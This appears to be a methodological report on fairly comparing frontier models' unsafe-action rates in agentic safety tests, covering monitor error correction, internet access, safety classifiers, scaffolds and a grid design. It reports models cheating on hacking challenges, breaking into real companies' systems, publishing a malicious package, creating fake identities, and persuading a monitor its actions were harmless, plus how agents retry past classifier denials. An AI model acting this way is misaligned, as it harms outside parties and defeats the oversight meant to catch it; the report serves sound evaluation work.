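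Runs that end for technical reasons are harder to interpret because they give little evidence about the model's choices. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) limited each simulated run to 200 turns. Agents often used all their turns while stuck on an early step, such as solving a CAPTCHA. Souly and colleagues therefore treat their figures for the later, more serious steps as lower bounds. In the related study by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 frequently filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and might have gone further in longer runs.

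When runs are cut short mainly for one model, that model looks safer than it is. Leaving out the shortened runs can make it look less safe than it is, because a shortened run is informative if it contains an unsafe action and ambiguous if it doesn't. It is better to keep all the runs, record how each one ended, and check whether the models still rank in the same order when every run is judged only up to the same turn.

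### AISI's study of cheating

AISI's study of cheating used an automatic monitor to make a large count. The agents had to find flags by hacking simulated systems within stated rules, and nobody prompted them to cheat. The monitor, a language model, read each transcript, including the visible reasoning, and labelled both single actions and whole runs. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed.

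All five models attempted to cheat in some runs. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which also gives the count for the highest rate (67 of 475 runs). The last column combines AISI's account with The Decoder's.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | AISI lacked full access |
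| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | No sign of the violation in 40% of cheating cases |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | AISI lacked full access |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | No reasoning written in 87% of cheating cases |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | AISI had access |

AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods shape the behaviour a good deal. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly cheated by attacking systems outside the target or searching the internet for answers, while the Claude models tended to get around the restrictions of their test environment. A monitor that is better at recognising one of these kinds of cheating would miss more cheating by one company's models than by the other's.

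AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. This holds as long as false alarms are rare. If the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of honest runs, false alarms would add nearly two percentage points to each rate, and a model that never cheated would still score 2%. People searching by hand also tend to find the obvious cases, so a monitor can do well when tested on those cases and still miss subtler cheating.

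The differences in the reasoning column make the ranking harder to interpret. Cheating is easier to detect when a monitor can see an agent write "this is probably not allowed, but" than when it sees only commands. AISI had less of this evidence for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it may have missed more of their cheating. Both models still scored above the two Claude models, which suggests that better access would have widened those gaps. But it could have narrowed them if the missing reasoning contained innocent explanations for actions that looked suspicious. For Opus 4.7, AISI's access didn't help in most cases because the model had written nothing about the action in question.

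When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they admitted their attempts inconsistently and described them as wrong less than half the time. A count that relied on these admissions would make the models that admit the least look safer than they are.

### What a search can miss

A monitor can also miss an unsafe action because it was never given the transcript. This happened in Anthropic's first search for break-ins. The company wanted to disclose quickly, so it used an AI agent to select runs with possible internet access, which produced the set of about 141,000. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed that the selection had left out a set of runs that also had access. Those runs included a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

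The company then scanned the roughly 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, since a search that missed one would be unreliable, but it is weak evidence that the search would catch different kinds of incidents. Anthropic's conclusion also doesn't cover milder misconduct.

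If a company searched one model's transcripts thoroughly and another's quickly, the first model would look worse. The same can happen when an alarm leads reviewers to a particular model. In July, the alarm came from a Mythos 5 run, but AISI then reviewed every model's runs, which greatly reduces this bias.

Some models are also harder to catch because of what they write. Anthropic tested newly built monitors that examine an agent's reasoning after the run. The monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed the one in which Mythos 5 published malicious software. The model had repeatedly claimed that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was at risk. With such a monitor, a model whose reasoning convincingly presents its actions as harmless gets a lower count than one that takes the same actions without comment. One remedy is to have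 a second monitor judge the actions and their results without seeing the reasoning, and to send cases where the two monitors disagree to human reviewers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study with 6,442 human-checked samples, describes the general problem as model shift, in which an automatic judge validated on one model's output becomes less accurate when applied to models with a different style.

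### Correcting a monitor's errors

Medical researchers have long faced the same difficulty with screening tests, which miss some patients and flag some healthy people. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

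When counting unsafe runs, the observed rate is the share of all runs that the monitor flags. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe runs that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe runs that it does not flag. The correction is the equation that Chouldechova and colleagues use for a judge's measured rate, solved for the true rate α. In their equation, s is the sensitivity and f is 1 − specificity.

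Suppose the monitor flags 12% of model A's runs and 9% of model B's. Its specificity is 0.98 for both, so it wrongly flags 2% of safe runs. It catches 80% of A's unsafe runs but only 50% of B's, perhaps because B writes less about what it is doing. The corrected rates are:

- Model A: (0.12 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.78 = 12.8%
- Model B: (0.09 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.48 = 14.6%

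The order has reversed. Model B looked a quarter safer than A and now looks slightly worse.

Even without a monitor's error rates, a reader can calculate how much its sensitivity would have to differ between models to overturn a published ranking. If false alarms are negligible, the true rate is the observed rate divided by the sensitivity. Mythos Preview's 7.8% and GPT-5.4's 14.1% would then reflect equal rates of cheating only if the monitor were 55% as sensitive to Mythos Preview's cheating as to GPT-5.4's. That is a large difference, though the example above has a larger one than is usually needed to overturn a ranking. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, at 12.6% and 11.4%, the rates would be equal if the monitor were 90% as sensitive to GPT-5.5's cheating as to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so their order is very weak evidence of which model cheats more.

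False alarms matter most when unsafe actions are rare. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) calculates that if 1% of cases contained a real fault, only 25% of the warnings from its strongest judge would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% of cases did. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but when faults are rarer, there are more safe cases for it to flag by mistake. For the same reason, a monitor with a specificity of 0.98 can't distinguish a model that is unsafe in 0.5% of runs from one that is never unsafe unless people check the flags. If the monitor flags fewer than 2% of runs, the formula that corrects for its errors gives a negative rate, which evaluators replace with zero.

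The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe runs at the same rate. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. At J = 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

Measuring J once and using it for every model can rank the models wrongly, though it saves on expensive human labels. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one model, Gemma 4 31B, grade the exam answers of two smaller models. Its J was similar for both in mathematics (0.64 and 0.67) but not in biology (0.18 and 0.53). In one of the two subjects, a correction that used shared error rates ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

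Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before sharing a correction. This removes much of the saving in labeling, because the evaluator needs labels for every model to find out whether labels for one would have been enough. The tests used exam answers, and it is an open question whether sharing a correction works better or worse for agent transcripts. These are longer and differ more in style, so it would be unwise to assume that error rates carry over.

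### Estimating the error rates by human review

Reviewers need to check both the runs that the monitor flagged and the runs that it passed, because the flagged runs reveal only false alarms, not the unsafe actions the monitor missed.

In the model B example, the monitor flagged 45 of 500 runs. Reviewers examine all 45 and confirm that 36 are unsafe. They also examine a random 100 of the 455 unflagged runs and find eight unsafe ones. At that rate, the 455 would include about 36 unsafe runs. The monitor therefore caught about 36 of 72 unsafe runs, for a sensitivity of 0.50, and wrongly flagged nine of roughly 428 safe runs, for a specificity of 0.98. The review also gives a direct estimate of the true rate, 72 of 500, or a little over 14%. The correction formula is useful when the evaluator wants to apply these error rates to further runs by the same model under the same conditions.

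If unsafe runs are very rare, a random sample of unflagged runs may contain none. Evaluators can then insert unsafe actions into ordinary transcripts, which gives them many known cases for measuring sensitivity. These inserted actions should resemble the unsafe actions each model takes, and they may be easier to spot than real ones.

Reviewers should not know which model produced a transcript or see the monitor's verdict on it. Someone who expects the worst of Mythos 5 may read an ambiguous command as an attack. Removing model names helps, though experienced reviewers may recognise a model's style. In the joint exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, the human reviewers could consult the model judges' verdicts. That saves time, but people tend to defer to an answer they can already see, so the measured disagreement between humans and judges may be too low. Two people should label each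 run independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and the evaluator should report how often the first two disagreed.

The labels are themselves a sample, so the error rates are uncertain, and this has to carry through to the result. For a separate set of labelled runs, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + r² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / (se + sp − 1)²

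Here p is the observed rate in n test runs and r is the corrected rate. The sensitivity, se, is estimated from m₁ runs labelled unsafe, and the specificity, sp, from m₀ runs labelled safe. The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty from the test runs, from the specificity and from the sensitivity.

Suppose each model in the worked example had 500 test runs, and reviewers had separately labelled 50 unsafe and 200 safe runs from each. The approximate 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, is then 8% to 17% for model A and 7% to 22% for model B. Model B's range is wider because its J is lower. If the evaluator had treated the error rates as exactly known, B's range would have been about 9% to 20%. The reversal removes the grounds for calling B safer, but with ranges this wide it doesn't prove that B is worse. More labelled runs might show which model is safer.

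Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a limited labelling budget between safe and unsafe runs. They start with a small pilot, for instance ten of each, and then collect more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. When unsafe actions are rare, that is often the safe runs, because their contribution is multiplied by (1 − r)², which is close to one, while that of the unsafe runs is multiplied by r², which is tiny.

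The variance formula treats runs as independent, which the July runs were not, because later agents reused what earlier ones had left on GitHub. The cluster bootstrap, a resampling method, can account for this dependence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it for a model that judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program drew whole papers at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the observed rate. It then drew a new sensitivity and specificity from the range that the human labels allowed (the judge had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 others) and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. For agent tests, the program would draw whole scenarios or groups of connected runs instead of papers, separately for each model.

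A simpler check is to flip some of the monitor's labels at random and see whether the ranking changes. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering several countries, did this 1,000 times at the observed error rates and at higher ones, and the order of the models stayed largely the same. Random flips can't reveal a judge that systematically favours some models, as the paper acknowledges, so detecting that bias still requires labelled runs from each model.

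## Setting internet access, classifiers and scaffolds for every model

A comparison is unfair if the models worked under different conditions, even if their actions were labeled accurately. An evaluator can set internet access, the safety filters, the scaffold and its limits, and the wording of the task. Using the same settings for every model removes one source of distortion, but a setting can still affect one model much more than another. This happens often enough that a ranking based on a single setting is rarely reliable.

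### Internet access

An agent can have no network access beyond its link to the model, a simulated internet, restricted access to approved addresses, or the open internet. The choice limits which unsafe actions are possible. An agent with no network access can damage only the test machines. On a simulated internet, it can deceive a fictional maintainer, and the evaluator can count this without risk to anyone. However, the model may notice that the people are not real. Restricted access may let the agent download tools but not post on GitHub. On the open internet, it can do everything that Mythos 5 did in July.

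Most measurements of this effect concern cheating. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, describes a test in which Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked just Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks, and its *leaderboard integrity update* names finding solutions on the internet as the most common loophole. Neither source measures harm to outsiders, but if blocking one site can change a score this much, it is too vague to report only that models had internet access.

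An evaluator can give every agent the same internet access by sending all traffic through the same gateway, with the same list of permitted addresses, and checking the gateway from inside the test machine before each run. Some developers also offer a web search that runs on their own servers. A firewall around the test machine doesn't block this search, so the evaluator has to switch it off separately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to allow no connection except the one to the model, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the evaluation begins.

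The open internet can't be held constant across tests, because websites change and agents leave things behind. When Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's system, it found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. A gateway that permits downloads but blocks uploads avoids much of this variation and still logs each attempt to post something. If past tests gave models different access, a reader can compare only the actions that were possible for all of them, such as attacks on forbidden machines inside the range.

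### What the prompt said and what was true

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What else was wrong or confusing | What the agent did | How it ended |
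|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the task pointed to a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI | Published a malicious package under that name | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Attacked the real company | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Attacked neighbouring systems and entered one | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
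| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The agent had accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into another party's machine | It ran out of tokens |

A test's records need to state both what the model was told about network access and what access someone verified it had. Anyone who classified these tests by their prompts would have listed them as "no internet" and wrongly assumed that harm to outsiders was impossible.

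Anthropic thinks the false statement may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it encountered were real. To test how much such beliefs mattered, its researchers edited what the models had just seen at certain points in the transcripts, then restarted them from there. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the network was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, not a replica, stopped it from uploading by the original route, though in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

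Opus 4.7 already described the company as real but assumed that the organisers had included it. Adding the company's registration record barely changed how often the model acted against the site (67% of replays, compared with 69% before). A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and what remained was mostly harmless reading. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

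The same sentence in a prompt can restrain one model without affecting another. Telling both models "these systems are real" would probably have favoured Mythos 5 in a comparison, while telling both "you have no permission to enter" might have favoured Opus 4.7. The replays began in the middle of different attacks, so they can't show which model is safer overall.

### Classifiers that log and classifiers that block

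A safety classifier can be turned off, set to log the actions it would flag without affecting the run, or set to block them. Blocking changes the run in ways that depend on the product. Some classifiers end the session at the first flag, while others block only the flagged action, send the agent a reason and let it continue.

Anthropic checked both kinds of classifier against the transcripts of the first three incidents. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while the agent was still reading the instructions, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking contest. They would therefore have blocked a perfectly behaved agent too. A hacking test with these classifiers on would produce a count near zero for any model, and the evaluator would learn nothing about the models' restraint. When Anthropic scored only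 the agents' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the agent reached the public internet.

The other filter is part of auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that lets the agent work without asking permission for each step. The filter checks each proposed action and can deny it. Anthropic assessed that it would have caught two of the three incidents.

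| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied | What the model did after a denial, in a limited number of replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried something similar and met another denial |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

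The 7% may be due to the filter's instructions not to block the intended activities of a hacking contest. So a filter that is on for every model can still affect their runs differently, depending on how ordinary each agent's actions look.

These percentages describe what the agents did when nothing blocked them. In a live test, the first denial would have changed the rest of the run. Opus 4.7 might have given up the attack after one denial, while Mythos 5 might have kept going and received dozens. An agent that keeps trying can also get past a filter that denies most attempts. If a filter denied 66% of attempts and an agent made five independent attempts at the same act, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.66⁵, or 87%. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that denies one attempt tends to deny small variations on it too. Anthropic saw only simple workarounds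 from Mythos 5 and expects that auto mode would have broadly stopped the model, but says it did not test this enough to know how often the model would have succeeded.

Anything a replay shows after the first block is a guess, but it can reliably measure the share of runs in which the first unsafe action comes before the first flag. Those actions would have happened with the filter on, provided the agent didn't know about the filter, so this share is a lower bound on the rate of runs with an unsafe action when the filter is on. Finding the full rate requires new runs with the filter blocking. Evaluators have to decide beforehand what ends such a run, because auto mode asks the user whether to continue after three denials in a row, and nobody is there to answer in an unattended test.

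To compare the models' own tendencies, an evaluator should turn every filter off or set it to log without blocking. Most classifiers run on the developer's servers, so an outside evaluator usually needs the developer's help to do this. The evaluator should then confirm the setting by sending a harmless request that the filter normally blocks. If one developer won't switch its filter off, the evaluator can run the other models with filters on and off. All the models can then be compared with filters on, and the other models' filter-off results will show how much the missing result might matter.

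The same record should include any live safety monitoring. After the incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier protects outsiders but shortens the runs of whichever model triggers it most.

### How much the scaffold changes the count

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in up to five scaffolds each, for a total of 51 model-scaffold combinations. Each of its 212 tasks was a software job in which the user's request, or something planted in the files, pushed the agent towards a harmful act such as leaking passwords. Programs checked whether the harm had occurred. Each task also had a harmless twin, and the task was eligible for a combination only if the agent completed the twin in all four attempts, so that incompetent agents would not look safe. The table shows,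 for five of the models, the share of eligible tasks on which each model caused harm in at least one of four runs.

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | not run | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
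| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | not run | 56.5% | 57.4% |

GLM-5.3 had the second-lowest rate of the 11 models in Mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, and the third-highest of nine in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both, so a difference in skill doesn't explain the change. For most of the other models in the table, rates varied by less than ten points across all their scaffolds. GLM-5.3's rate was 11 points below Kimi-K3's in Mini-SWE-agent and 33 points above it in Codex, so the order of the two models depended on which scaffold an evaluator used.

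Feng and colleagues suggest that one cause is wording that encourages persistence. The Codex instructions ask the agent to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such instruction. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 recognised that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but went ahead because its instructions were to work autonomously. In another run, it concluded that the same instructions didn't address safety, and stopped. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.3's rate was also 17 points higher in Pi than in Mini-SWE-agent, neither of which has such wording, and Codex raised the rates of Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol by only three or four points.

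The scaffold also had a large effect in *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which planted malicious instructions in 128 workflows and ran each three times per combination of model and scaffold. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw scaffold and 12.6% in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two scaffolds. Bai and colleagues think the scaffolds differ in how they show the model where text came from and what the user has authorised.

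The choice of model can still matter more than the scaffold. *ActBench* (2026) reports that changing only the model shifted the attack success rate by 84.3%, while changing only the scaffold shifted it less. However, it compared scaffolds on only one model, which was vulnerable in at least 73.7% of malicious runs in every scaffold, so the scaffolds could differ by at most about 26 points. Feng and colleagues found that weak models tend to be unsafe in every scaffold and that stronger ones depend more on the scaffold, so a single vulnerable model is a poor test of how much scaffolds matter.

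Averages across models can also hide a scaffold's effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, both directly and through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points each. The third, which split each question into parts for separate workers, lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because it dropped the multiple-choice options. On the flattery questions, that scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average of those two changes is a gain of only 1 point, although the scaffold changed the difference between the two models' scores by 35.6 points.

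None of these experiments measures exactly what happened in July. Feng, Bai and their colleagues tempted the agents with bad instructions, and Gringras scored answers instead of actions. It is therefore less certain how much a scaffold affects misconduct that nobody suggests to the agent.

### One common scaffold or each developer's own

A common scaffold gives every model the same tools, instructions and memory, so it suits a comparison of tendencies. But it can still favour some models. Feng and colleagues did not run GPT models in Claude Code or Claude models in Codex, because each scaffold drops the hidden reasoning of the other company's models when it sends the conversation back to them at each step.

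Using each developer's own scaffold avoids that handicap and comes closer to what customers receive, but the results then reflect the developer's engineering as well as the model's behaviour. Models also don't always do better in their own scaffolds. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared scaffolds associated with several model families against Inspect, an open-source testing framework, on the same 570 cases. DeepSeek's model completed 4.4 percentage points more of them in its own scaffold, while GLM completed 6.8 points fewer. A Qwen model succeeded on 75 cases only in its own scaffold and on 59 others only in Inspect, so its average changed little even though its results differed on almost a quarter of the cases. These figures measure task success, not unsafe actions.

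The best arrangement is to run every model in a plain common scaffold that preserves its reasoning, then repeat part of the test in each developer's own scaffold. If the models rank in the same order both times, the choice of scaffold matters little for that comparison. If the order changes, the evaluator should report both rankings and state what each is meant to measure.

Misconduct can also come from the scaffold itself. If a scaffold's instruction file included the answers to some of the tasks, the model would seem to cheat in every run, although the person who wrote the file had cheated. Terminal-Bench treats such cases separately from a model's own shortcuts. An attempt in which the model exploits a loophole scores zero, but for cheating of this kind the organisers remove the whole submission and decide whether the organisation behind it may resubmit. Evaluators of unsafe actions should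 make the same distinction. They can read the scaffold's prompts and files before the test, and run a second model in the same scaffold. If unrelated models all take the same odd step in one scaffold and never in another, the scaffold is the likely source.

### Memory, limits and reasoning effort

Summaries of earlier work can change what a model appears to believe partway through a run. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% early in the run, then dropped to between roughly 5% and 25% well before the first summary. It fell almost to zero after the first summary and jumped to about 40% after the second. The answers may not reflect how the model would have acted, but they are a good reason to use the same summarising method for every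 model and to save each summary. Models with larger context windows need fewer summaries, so the evaluator may have to trigger summaries at the same transcript length for every model.

Limits on turns and time need to match the environment as well as each other. The internal research model started attacking neighbouring machines after its target machine shut down on schedule and the run continued. A shutdown after 24 hours affects only the models still working then, so the target machine should stay up longer than the longest permitted run.

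A scaffold may also impose its own limits. Feng and colleagues gave every combination 900 seconds per user turn, but Mini-SWE-agent was also limited to 40 model calls on most tasks, which could have cut off some harmful acts. The call limit is unlikely to explain GLM-5.3's low rate in Mini-SWE-agent, since the model completed as many harmless twins there as in Codex. Feng and colleagues also reran attempts that exceeded the time limit, which removed the slowest runs from the results. Those runs could matter most in a test of persistent misbehaviour.

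Evidence on reasoning effort is more limited. Gringras cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which longer chains of reasoning reduced safety across 13 models. Equal treatment is hard to define because one company's "high" setting may produce several times as much reasoning as another's. Giving every model the same number of reasoning tokens isn't equal either if one model needs more of them for the same work. A more practical approach is to run each model at its default and maximum settings and report how many tokens it used.

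### Scope, prohibitions and a way out

Explicit limits reduce unsafe actions, but by different amounts for different models. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared prompts with and without safety warnings and found that the warnings lowered attack success for most models. Several models with medium or high rates improved substantially, while the Claude models improved little because their rates were already low. A test without a warning will therefore tend to show a wider gap between models than users who write careful prompts would see.

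The position of a warning in the context also affects how often a model stops. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Without the message, it never stopped. These replays began in the middle of an attack, and a rule stated at the outset might prevent an attack from starting. But in a run of a thousand turns, the opening instructions are far from the latest turn, and a summary may have dropped them. The evaluator should keep the scope rules in a part of the context that the scaffold never summarises.

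Anthropic now asks testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions instead of claims. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the claim "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat whatever it reaches as simulated.

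Every task also needs a solution that the rules allow, unless the test deliberately omits one. Even established benchmarks often have faulty tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the order of 19 agents (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Faults that affect every model alike may therefore have little effect on a ranking of skill. This is less reassuring for counts of unsafe actions, because an impossible task instead measures whether the agent gives up or breaks the rules.

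An agent that meets an impossible task needs a way to stop. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a test of agents that use risky third-party add-ons, found that constraints in the scaffold determine whether an agent can explicitly end a dangerous task. In Anthropic's incidents, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed because the command was broken, and tried seven more times during the run. When researchers gave the internal research model a working command for ending a broken task, and told it that it would not be penalised, it gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A scaffold without a working stop command will produce more unsafe runs, particularly from models that would otherwise have stopped. Every model should have the same command, and the evaluator should test that it works.

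### Crossing every model with the same settings

Models react differently to the same setting, so the most informative design is to run every model in each of a few chosen settings. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) set a precedent in *Propensity Inference* by varying 12 features of the environment and using a statistical model to estimate how much each one changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour.

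Testing every combination soon takes too many runs. Four kinds of network, three filter modes, two scaffolds and two wordings make 48 combinations, so running three models 30 times in each takes 4,320 runs. A smaller plan starts from one baseline and changes one thing at a time. In the example below, the baseline has a simulated internet, filters that only log, a common scaffold, a clear statement of scope and a task with a permitted solution. The numbers give the order of the first 12 runs, all on the same task.

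| Model | Baseline | Filter blocks | Developer's own scaffold | No permitted solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

These 12 runs form a block. The evaluator runs the block three times for each of ten tasks, in a new random order each time, which gives 360 runs, or 30 in each cell of the grid. Comparing the models within a column shows how they differ under one setting, and each row shows how one model reacts when the setting changes. If model A's rate rises by 30 points when the task has no permitted solution and model B's rises by five, the 25-point difference is the part of their gap that depends on that setting.

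Random order protects the comparison from anything that changes during the test, such as a server fault or an unannounced update to a model. Running the test in complete blocks also keeps the comparison usable if the test ends early. If AISI had done this in July, it could have used every block completed before it stopped the runs, with an equal number of runs for each model.

Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment. Feng and colleagues used a fresh container, a disposable virtual workspace, for every attempt. Bai and colleagues also restored the agent's stored memory and the simulated services. Otherwise an agent can exploit what an earlier one left behind, as happened on GitHub in July. Nobody can reset GitHub, so runs on the open internet should take place one at a time, with new accounts for each and a clean-up afterwards. Some traces may still remain, which is a strong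 reason to use a simulated internet for most of the grid and the real one for only a few closely watched runs.

Because the grid changes one thing at a time, it can't show what happens when two changes occur together, for example when a filter blocks the only permitted route on an already difficult task. If the evaluator expects such an effect, they should add a column for that combination. Some cells may be impossible to fill, such as those for GPT models in Claude Code. The evaluator should leave these empty and state why, and the main ranking should use only the columns that every model completed.

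## How the same models scored in different test set-ups

After the July exercise, AISI and Anthropic each built simulated tests to see which models would repeat the worst of the behaviour. Several models took more than one of these tests, and some had very different rates from one test to another. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model newer than Mythos 5, acted harmfully in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's test but tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs in AISI's.

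### AISI's 100 scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models the same 100 simulated hacking challenges, with every model's classifiers off. Each scenario named a target and the networks the agent could attack. It began partway through, with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Souly and colleagues, who used the same evaluation in their earlier report on OpenAI's models, write that the summary left some leads open but did not include attacking an outside software project among the suggested next steps.

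AISI ran the scenarios in a version of Petri, a testing tool in which one language model simulates the environment for another. Claude Opus 5 simulated everything the agents reached, including the output of each command, the websites and the replies from software maintainers.

The researchers sorted what the agents did into five stages:

1. Investigating a third party, such as the maintainer of an open-source project
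2. Developing and testing an attack
3. Creating a fake identity
4. Trying to influence a human reviewer
5. Trying to deliver malicious code to the third party

The last three stages would affect people outside the task if the internet were real, but the first two would not. The table shows the share of runs that reached the last stage and the conditions that still differed between models. GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI model that came after GPT-5.6 Sol.

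| Model | Runs per scenario | Total runs | Attempted delivery | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 5 | 500 | 60% | Median of 196 turns in full-length runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 300 | 32% | Median of 146 turns in full-length runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 200 | 8% | Reached its context limit in 153 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 500 | 7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 500 | 1% | Reached its context limit in 6 runs |
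| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 3 | 300 | 0.3% | Reached its context limit in 2 runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 300 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 500 | 0% | Reasoning set to "xhigh" instead of "max" |

The two models at the bottom both scored zero, but they behaved differently. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack, as did every other model except Opus 5.5, but it never delivered one and mostly cited practical barriers. Opus 5.5 never prepared an attack, and mostly reasoned that one would be harmful or out of scope.

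### What a common protocol left unequal

Differences in the number of repetitions have little effect on the comparison. Each model repeated all its scenarios equally often, so each scenario has the same weight in every model's rate. But the rates for models with fewer runs are less precise.

The difference in the number of turns is a little more worrying. AISI limited each run to 200 turns, but it counted the turns of the model simulating the environment, and the agents got fewer. In runs that used the whole budget, GPT-6 Astra had about a quarter fewer turns than Mythos 5. If its rate had risen in proportion to its turns, it would have reached about 43%, so having fewer turns probably doesn't explain why it scored below Mythos 5.

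The context limit matters most for Opus 4.8. AISI didn't summarise the agents' work during these runs, and Opus 4.8 reasoned at much greater length than the other models. In 153 of its 200 runs, it filled its one-million-token context window before reaching the turn limit. It created a fake identity in 54 runs but tried to influence a reviewer in only 11. For the other models, the rates at those two stages were closer together, which suggests that the limit cut off some of Opus 4.8's attacks. If all 54 runs had gone on to delivery, its rate would have been 27% instead of 8%. With more context, it might have scored far above GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one point above.

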